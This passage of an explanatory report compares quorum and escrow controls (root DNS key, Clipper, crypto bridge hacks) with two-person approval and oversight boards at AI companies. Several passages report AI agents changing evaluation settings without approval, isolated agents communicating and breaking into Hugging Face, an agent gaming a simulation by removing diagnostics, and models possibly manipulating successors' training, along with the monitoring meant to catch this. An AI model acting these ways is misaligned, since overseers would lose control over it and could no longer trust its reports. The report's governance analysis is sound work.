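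A supplier can also disrupt plans to replace a key. In April 2023 the maker of IANA's signing devices decided to stop producing them, and keys could not be moved from them to another company's devices, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023). IANA still created a planned key that month, meant to last until about 2029, but retired it unused and made another on new hardware in 2024. That key took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS.

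None of these incidents exposed the key. But it is an RSA key, and a quorum can't protect it from someone who can calculate it from the public key. Under IANA's disaster plan for that case, staff would choose a new algorithm or key length, make a new key and ask everyone who relies on the old one to install it.

### The Clipper chip and its two escrow agents

The root key's guardians help an operator use its own key, whereas the escrow system that the Clinton administration proposed in April 1993 would let the government decrypt other people's communications. The administration's Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency, would encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the manufacturer split into two parts that revealed nothing separately. One part went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department.

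At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted it with its own permanent key and sent the result with the call in a block of data called the law enforcement access field. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, read the chip's serial number from this field and ask both agents for their parts of the permanent key. They could then combine the parts, recover the temporary key and listen.

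The government argued that court-ordered wiretaps helped convict drug traffickers, organised criminals and terrorists, and that widespread strong encryption would make those orders worthless. It also argued that Clipper would protect ordinary callers better than the encryption standard of the time, since its keys had 80 bits instead of 56. Using it was voluntary, and splitting the keys meant that no single corrupt official could eavesdrop.

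Critics answered that both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the police and intelligence agencies that would ask for the keys. The agents checked only that a request came with the right legal certification, much as a missile crew checks only that an order is genuine. The chip's algorithm was also secret, so outside cryptographers could not examine it freely. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

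Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field passed a 16-bit check. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts, or about 42 minutes on the card Blaze tested. The call would still be encrypted, but the government could not use the field to decrypt it. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls, but it was practical for stored messages or email. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

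Officials next tried to persuade companies to deposit keys with private agents. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Steven Bellovin, replied in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), objecting to escrow in general rather than to a flaw in a particular chip. Normally, only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message. Escrow adds another way to read it that neither of them controls, and someone has to guard that access for as long as the key could unlock anything. An agent that stores many people's keys is a much more attractive target than any one of those people, and its employees can be bribed or tricked.

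The demand for speed made this worse, because law enforcement wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. An escrow agent would have little time to investigate a forged request, and the victim could not object. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that systems can discard temporary keys after a conversation so that a later key theft doesn't expose it, and that escrow removes this protection. They doubted that anyone knew how to build an escrow system securely for millions of users and thousands of police agencies.

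They were predicting failures in a system that did not yet exist, so they could not say how often it would fail. A later case in Greece supports the prediction. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to more than a hundred people, including the prime minister. Those functions involved no escrowed keys, but the intruders were using access built for the police.

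The argument applies only partly to AI councils. Clipper's two agents could together decrypt a conversation without the caller's help. If an AI council held a complete copy of the key to a model's weights, thieves could likewise steal it from the council instead of the developer. If the developer and the council each held part of the key, as in the split described earlier, stealing the council's part would not be enough to unlock the model. A council that only signs approvals is safer still, because its keys can't decrypt anything. Abelson and colleagues saw no good reason to escrow signing keys, since anyone who obtained a copy could forge the owner's signature. Each council member should therefore create their own signing key and never deposit a copy with the developer.

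### Arbitrum's elected council

Blockchains have councils with much broader powers. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and records the results there. Its users leave their assets in a "bridge", a program on Ethereum that releases them on withdrawal. Anyone who can rewrite that program can take the assets.

Arbitrum's token holders normally approve changes to the software by voting, which takes time. A Security Council of twelve can change it immediately if nine members sign. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, by OpenZeppelin, a security company that sits on the council, put the assets in Arbitrum's bridge at more than $14 billion.

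Six of the twelve seats come up for election every six months, and each member serves for a year. Candidates have a week to come forward and another week to gather pledges totaling at least 0.2 percent of the tokens that can vote. The Arbitrum Foundation then spends two weeks checking the candidates. In the final three-week vote, a ballot counts in full during the first week, after which its weight falls steadily to zero, so a vote cast a week before the end counts half. This makes last-minute vote buying less useful. Both token holders and other council members can remove a member.

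Token holders vote in proportion to their holdings, so large holders have the most say over who guards everyone's money. This method is still more independent than IANA's, where the operator draws up the list, or Clipper's, where the government appointed two of its own departments.

OpenZeppelin listed ways to attack the council, including threats, bribes, malware and candidates with fake identities. An attacker who spent a billion dollars on each of nine members would still make $5 billion. OpenZeppelin wanted no more than three members to serve under pseudonyms, because nobody can be sure who controls them. Blocking an emergency action takes four members, so one person behind all three pseudonyms could not block it alone.

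OpenZeppelin also wanted to let organisations join, with up to three employees each able to sign for the organisation. Someone would then nearly always be awake to respond. If each employee is unavailable 10 percent of the time, all three are unavailable only 0.1 percent of the time. But if each has a 5 percent chance of being hacked, the chance that a thief gets the organisation's signature rises to 14 percent. OpenZeppelin accepted that risk to get faster responses.

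The main dispute is over whether the council should be able to change the software or only veto other people's changes. If thieves captured a council with only a veto, they could freeze the network's development but not take anyone's money. But such a council could not repair a fault while thieves were exploiting it. Attackers might also submit many harmful proposals at once, hoping that the members would miss one.

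OpenZeppelin, which disclosed its interest as a member, recommended keeping the emergency power for now and reconsidering once the network has automatic circuit breakers or much less money in its bridge. Its argument is strongest where losses are immediate and permanent, as when someone drains a bridge. An AI developer can usually switch off a faulty model or restore the previous one, so an AI council has less need for the power to make changes itself. Giving the council only a veto would also stop thieves who captured it from installing their own model.

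Members also have to decide what counts as an attack. Identifying a bug is a technical question, but a proposal that hands the treasury to a few large holders may be valid under the voting rules. OpenZeppelin asks whether a proposal uses up a shared resource in bad faith to benefit a select few, and admits that the answer will always be subjective. An AI council asked to rule on a specification that favours the company would make the same kind of judgement.

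### Ronin, where five keys had one owner

In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from the bridge of Ronin, a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, the computers that approved withdrawals.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's token holders. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, the DAO gave it permission to sign on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. When the thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems, they got four keys and the use of the fifth. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that they got in through a fake job offer to one of the company's engineers. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

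The quorum was weak from the start because one company held four keys, so an intruder there needed only one more signature. The nine validators therefore gave little more protection than two independent holders would have, and the temporary permission reduced that to the protection of one. Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. It raised the threshold to eight signatures and began adding validators. A rule that no organisation may control more than one key, directly or by delegation, would have addressed the cause.

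### Bybit, where the screen showed something else

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. On 21 February 2025, its signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The instruction they signed instead replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI again blamed North Korea.

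The signers used a website run by Safe, a company that makes software for shared wallets. Hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to add code to the website that became active only for particular wallets, including Bybit's. The signers' hardware devices received the real instruction but displayed it as technical data that few people could interpret. About two minutes after the theft, the hackers removed their code from the site.

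Every signature was valid and came from the right person. As with Citibank's loan software, more signers would not have helped if they had all used the same website. OpenZeppelin concluded that signers must be able to work out what they are signing without relying on somebody else's tools. It proposed requiring candidates for Arbitrum's council to explain what a sample transaction would do, and it expected members to decode real transactions on their own computers.

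Keeping keys on separate computers does not prevent theft if thieves compromise each of those computers. In October 2024, malware infected the computers of at least three developers at the lending platform Radiant Capital and showed them ordinary transactions while they signed harmful ones. Radiant lost about $50 million. Its wallet had eleven key holders but needed only three signatures, so the eight who had not signed offered no protection.

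### Which part broke

| System | Who chose the holders | What a quorum could do | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | The operator, from volunteers | Approve three months of signing keys | A lock, then travel |
| Clipper | The US government | Unlock a chip's calls | A 16-bit check, and public trust |
| Arbitrum | Token holders | Change the software at once | No failure described here; its powers are in dispute |
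| Ronin | Sky Mavis and its partners | Release money from the bridge | Independence of the holders |
| Bybit | The company | Move money or replace the wallet's program | The signers' screens |

Clipper came closest to a cryptographic failure, but Blaze defeated its escrow without breaking the encryption, because the designers had made one check too short. At Ronin and Bybit, the signatures and the quorum rule worked as intended. The thieves got enough genuine signatures at Ronin by breaking into one company, and at Bybit by deceiving the people who signed. These cases are not a random sample, since thefts attract investigations and quiet successes do not, but losses this large show that a quorum with sound rules can still provide almost no protection in practice.

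The root key has the best record of these systems, but it is also used for the easiest task. Its officers meet four times a year to approve a short list of keys, whose fingerprint a person can read aloud, and nobody needs the key at short notice. Ronin's validators had to approve withdrawals all day, so they were computers connected to the internet, and Sky Mavis took over the fifth signature to keep up with demand.

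In the running example, retraining a model is closer to the root key's quarterly routine, while daily prompt edits are closer to Ronin's withdrawals. For a new model, the council could follow a procedure like the root ceremony. An outside tester would read out the fingerprint of the weights it had tested, and each member would compare it with the fingerprint shown on a signing device that the developer did not supply.

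The members would not learn from the ceremony what the model does. Nobody can read a model's weights and see whether they favour the company, as a skilled signer can decode a cryptocurrency transaction and see where the money will go. The members would have to rely on the tester's report, so a tester whom the developer chose or deceived could mislead all five, much as Safe's website misled Bybit's signers. The council should therefore choose its own testers and, for the most serious changes, have two work separately.

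## Two-person approval inside AI companies

An outside council would add to the approvals that AI companies already require from their own staff. This practice comes from ordinary computer security, where it stops an employee, or a hacker using that employee's account, from reaching valuable systems alone.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was an early public call to apply two-person approval to AI. The company wanted "two-party control" over every system that developers use to build, train, host and deploy their most capable models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a colleague for it, for a limited time and with a business reason. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way, and argued that small AI companies could too. It also suggested that the US government make such practices a condition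 of its contracts with AI and cloud companies.

Under this scheme, the colleague approves the engineer's access but not what the engineer does with it. An engineer who gets four hours on a server to fix a fault could use part of that time to replace the weights. To prevent that, someone also has to approve the change itself.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND gave developers a five-level scale for judging how well they protect model weights, based on which attackers they could keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority ones. Google DeepMind based its security targets on these levels in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, recommends roughly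 level 4 for the whole industry once models reach certain dangerous capabilities. But RAND designed the scale to measure protection against theft, so a company could in principle reach level 5 and still let its chief executive retrain the model alone.

### From plans to published rules

In October 2024, Anthropic's public log of policy changes listed 17 kinds of security measure that the company planned for ASL-3, its next level of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). One would require more than one person to authorise access to the weights. An employee would confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned mandatory review of production code. It said both controls were meant to reduce the risk of someone copying the weights out. A few other measures dealt with unwanted changes. For example, the security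 team would review changes to infrastructure, and software packages would need a record of their origin.

Anthropic put its ASL-3 standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and announced controls that included two-party authorisation for access to weights. Eight days earlier, it had reduced the range of attackers ASL-3 had to stop by 
extending an explicit exclusion for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore required a second person's approval but did not promise that this would stop a skilled employee determined to get around it.

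OpenAI's rules come closer to covering changes. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets security practices for models with "High" capability, meaning those that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Staff must authorise, test and approve every modification to systems, applications and infrastructure before deploying it. Changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review", and staff must keep records and be able to restore the previous version. The framework does not define critical infrastructure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the training data, the stored weights or the system prompt.

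OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. It lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and logging. Under insider threats, it lists staff screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity and running models in isolated environments, but not multi-party approval. OpenAI describes the list as incomplete.

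### Theft and tampering

Anthropic's current policy goes furthest on insiders, but mostly as advice. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendations apply once AI can replace a company's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. That argument should cover unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should restrain employees "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

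Anthropic's own column describes a planned "eyes on everything" system. The company would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders and training that departs from its published constitution. This would detect a bad change, perhaps quickly, but would not require anyone to approve it beforehand.

| Document | What a second person approves | Coverage of changes by authorised staff |
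|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Access to any system for building or running top models | Partial, since the colleague approves access and not the edit |
| Anthropic, October 2024 plans | Access to weights, and production code | Covers code; the stated aim is to prevent theft |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Changes to critical infrastructure | Covers whatever OpenAI counts as critical |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Access to unreleased weights | Indirect, by limiting who can reach the weights |
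| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model risk reports, at executive level | Recommends insider controls to the industry; plans monitoring for itself |

Most rules about access to weights aim to prevent theft. They also make some tampering harder, because an engineer without access to the stored weights cannot overwrite them. They offer much less protection against staff whose job is to change the model. A researcher who routinely starts training runs can give a model a new loyalty without copying the weights outside the company.

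None of these documents specifically requires a second person to approve a new specification, a change to the rewards used in training, or a new system prompt, which is what the xAI employees edited in the Grok incidents. Companies keep many security details secret and may have stricter internal rules, so the published documents are weak evidence of what staff do, but outsiders cannot rely on rules they haven't seen.

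Theft probably gets the emphasis because staff rarely need to copy a model's weights off the company's systems, so requiring a second approval for that causes little delay. Changing models is their daily work, and every extra approval slows it down. Theft also hurts the company directly, while a change that its own leaders want may hurt only other people.

### Who signs a release

A release decision covers a whole model, so a company can require more signatures for it than for each training run. Anthropic bases the decision on a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers. Internal experts draft the report, and the company collects criticism from other staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling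 Policy, then approve the report and decide whether plans for development and release are acceptable.

They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

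Two people therefore sign, but the procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. The officer, like the safety officer in the running example, also works for the company that the chief executive runs. Other staff have some means of objecting, since at least 200 employees receive the full report and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a breach of the policy.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but one person makes the final decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders. The decision-maker, called "OpenAI Leadership", is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's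 members for one-year terms and chooses the chair.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model, and its safety committee can review it, but the release doesn't need the consent of either. Reversal is useful when the model runs only on OpenAI's computers, but the board can't recall weights that the company has already published for anyone to download.

The two companies also differ over who can change these rules. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust, whereas OpenAI's leadership decides on changes through the same process it uses for releases. Anthropic has still changed its policy repeatedly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the company's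 unconditional safety commitments with the two columns. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It had issued four more versions by 8 July.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The April 2025 version had promised stricter treatment of "Critical" models, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, still citing the 2025 version. Four weeks later, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*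 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. This would move a safety check from release to training, when the weights change. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would put this into practice.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay about the first version, proposes a stricter rule under which four groups would all have to agree to a risky release, and any one of them could halt work in an emergency. The essay cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it. If each group had one signatory and no deputy, the 10 percent absence rate assumed earlier would block 34 percent of good releases.

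Neither company's release rules fit the running example well, because greater capability is their main trigger. OpenAI's framework applies when a deployment might cross a capability threshold and no earlier report addressed the risks of crossing it. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A retrained model that gives more weight to the company's instructions could be no more capable than the old one. The change might not trigger a new review at either company unless staff judged the new loyalty itself a serious risk.

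### What Anthropic's constitution says about Anthropic

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses the danger from the company's own leadership. If the people entitled to instruct Claude disagree about safety, the company's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for Claude, not on any special wisdom. It says it has internal mechanisms intended to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it aims to strengthen them, partly to make it easier for outsiders to trust its conduct.

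The constitution does not explain who operates these mechanisms or whether they can overrule the chief executive. It commits the company to an aim, and readers have to look for procedures in documents such as the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Claude is supposed to be another check. Anthropic tells it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that followed this instruction would limit a leader the way soldiers and officials do in Forethought's argument, by being able to refuse orders.

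This check works against a leader who gives a harmful order to the existing model. It is much weaker against a leader who can retrain the model first, because the new version may no longer refuse. The constitution asks Claude not to resist legitimate correction or retraining through deception or sabotage. This is sensible, since a model that resisted its developers would be dangerous if its values were wrong, but it means that people, not the model, have to control who can retrain it.

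### The public rules

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

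The word "separately" requires something closer to the independent checks that nurses rarely performed in Westbrook and colleagues' study. But the article governs what people do with a system's answer, so under this rule the company that supplies the system could still change the model behind it without a second person's consent.

The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the industry rather than regulate it. The accord encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models, and hire an external auditor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are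 in and out of control*, objects that the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking the agreement.

The accord's original text had no deadlines. The government's AI task force and company leaders agreed on some on 3 December, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

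By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

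A company could meet all these deadlines and still let its chief executive change a model alone. A dual-approval rule would fit naturally in the standards due in January, but each company writes its own standards. The auditors could still help by testing whether existing approval rules work. But Barings ignored its auditors' warning, so much depends on whether the board committee acts on their findings.

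### When AI writes the change and helps review it

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and helps review it, which makes it harder to say who counts as the two people in a two-person rule. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to rewrite the program that loads a model onto the servers, then approves the change. The company's software records the agent as the author and the engineer as the approver, so the engineer has made the change alone without breaking the rule. A company can close this gap by treating whoever directs the agent as the author and requiring a different person to approve the change.

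The reviewer may soon have too much to read. If each review takes 15 minutes and an engineer submits four changes a day, reviewing them takes an hour. If the engineer uses agents to produce 40 changes a day, reviewing them takes ten hours. The company must then slow down, review only the changes that matter most, or let AI do some of the reviewing.

Whether AI review helps depends on how many errors the AI misses and how much the human reviewer relies on it. Suppose a person misses 30 percent of errors when working alone, but misses 80 percent of the errors the AI missed after seeing that it approved the change. The least experienced radiologists went wrong about that often when an AI system misled them. If the AI misses 10 percent of errors, only 8 percent get past both reviewers. But if the AI shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code and misses 60 percent, 48 percent get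 past both, which is worse than the 30 percent the person would miss alone. On these figures, AI review helps only if the AI misses fewer than 37.5 percent of errors. The company could also have the person review the change before seeing the AI's verdict, which would keep the two checks independent.

This assumes that the errors are accidents. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) raises a different problem. A human who approves a harmful change knows before signing that they may lose their job or professional reputation, whereas an AI system has no career to protect. Developers can retrain it or switch it off afterwards, but the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

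His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could finish the job by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic test, but the scientists would lose the evidence that something was wrong. Scientists might be tempted to do the same but would have to worry about being found out. He concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it, and that controls should become stricter as a system gains the power to make changes that are hard to undo.

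One objection is that society doesn't punish autopilots or medical devices either. It holds their makers and users liable, which gives them a reason to be careful. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but argues that liability prevents harm only if it leads the organisation to put controls in place before the system acts. He also thinks it could backfire to build AI systems that care about their own future so that the threat of punishment deters them, because such a system might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

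His argument shows why an AI approver cannot fully replace a human one, though the fear of consequences did not make the three approvers at Citibank notice their mistake. An AI reviewer may well find more bugs than a tired colleague would, but it lacks even the limited independence from the company that a colleague has. An engineer can refuse an improper request from the chief executive, resign or go to the press, but whoever controls an AI reviewer's instructions can edit them until it approves.

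Agents can also make changes that nobody requested. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings without approval. A written rule that staff must consult a colleague does little to prevent this, so the systems themselves have to block such changes until a human approves them.

OpenAI has put much of its effort into monitoring. It now requires automated monitoring during reinforcement learning on its more capable models. According to The Next Web, the system samples every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Half an hour is fast for a human investigation, but an agent can alter a setting in seconds, so monitoring works best for changes that the company can reverse.

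Anthropic's policy treats AI systems as possible insiders alongside human employees. It warns that a model used widely inside a company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Once a model is used that widely, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect. If AI systems ran the tests and drafted the findings, the two executives who sign Anthropic's Risk Reports could both be relying on the same false information.

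The EU's rule on biometric matches avoids part of this problem by requiring two "natural persons", so software cannot count as either of them. Developers could adopt the same requirement for changes to weights, specifications and safeguards, and let AI reviewers advise both people. They would also have to require two-person approval for changes to the AI reviewers, because an engineer who can change a reviewer's prompt or replace its model alone can influence every approval that relies on it.

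## Trusts, boards and committees that can refuse a change

The two executives who sign Anthropic's risk reports both work for the company, and at OpenAI the chief executive can approve a release under the company's framework without anyone else's signature. To refuse something the chief executive wants, a body needs members the chief executive cannot dismiss. AI companies have tried several versions of such a body. As far as outsiders know, none holds a cryptographic key. Their power comes from charters, contracts and the right to appoint directors.

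A body that can refuse a change also has to hear about it before it happens. Two early attempts to set up such a body failed, one because the owner never agreed to give up control and the other because a partner went ahead with a change without asking.

### A structure Google refused and a board Microsoft bypassed

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking legal independence from Google. They argued that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders had obtained a promise of an ethics board at the time of the sale, when they could still back out. By 2021 Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers, and the founders had little bargaining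 power left.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, created a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in 2024, citing the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's model, then acknowledged that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

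OpenAI's directors knew no more about the test than the joint board did. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Nobody had mentioned the test at the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

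Microsoft could skip the review because it could already run the model on its own servers. Requiring a signature would have made the test harder to start, but Microsoft's engineers controlled those servers and could have removed the requirement. The joint board also depended on the two companies to report their own plans, and both wanted to release the product.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

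OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. On 17 November that year the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

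An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about AI safety as the cause, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). People often describe the dismissal as a safety board's attempt to stop a dangerous company, and Gioino repeats earlier reports that safety was part of the reason. The review's account and Gioino's partly overlap, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either, and some of what Hagey describes concerned safety approvals. But the board was not refusing a particular model or a change to one.

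The episode therefore tested the power to dismiss a leader, which proved weak because using it put every employee's job and shares at risk. The internet root key's officers have a similar problem, since they can protest only by staying away from a ceremony. A board with the power to delay one release for a month would ask much less of staff and investors, so they would have less reason to revolt.

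Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter warn that directors with the power to protect a mission can bring about the opposite of what they intend. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and the company lost more than $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman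 stayed and the people most worried about safety left.

Researchers found only three companies that had ever given guardians, such as a trust or board, power over investors. The arrangement failed at two, and the third, Anthropic's, was untested. Two failures are too few to show that guardians usually backfire, but the Ben & Jerry's case reveals a specific weakness. Unilever got around the directors by giving the disputed rights to someone else. An AI developer could do the same by transferring a model to a company outside its council's control.

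### The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

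The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee the strongest published power of refusal at any of these companies. The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation. A contract between the foundation and the corporation must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On these questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits.

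This makes the committee a custodial council with a veto, at least over whatever counts as safety and security. OpenAI's published release framework predates the agreement and does not mention the veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never said how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. If OpenAI retrained a model to give the company's instructions more weight, as in the running example, it could treat the change as a fix for erratic answers rather than a safety matter, and the committee might never see it.

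The agreement gives the committee broad access to information. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and the board's committees, and receives the same information as the directors, including anything on AI safety. The foundation can also use the corporation's staff, research and models for free, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. But directors can pass on only what they know. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating, and nobody understood what this meant until July, after agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier incidents. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the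 corporation.

Most members of the foundation's board also sit on the corporation's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. Delaware's attorney general required that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the foundation's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, was the only such director until September 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. Christiano can observe the corporation's board but has no vote there.

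The agreement does not protect committee members from removal by their fellow directors, so the foundation's board could replace a chair who refused too often. But it makes the committee itself harder to weaken. The foundation must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a weaker right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the changes that require 21 days' notice, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Forethought thought a powerful leader would find this kind of safeguard the hardest to abolish. However, Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for new terms should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable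 price.

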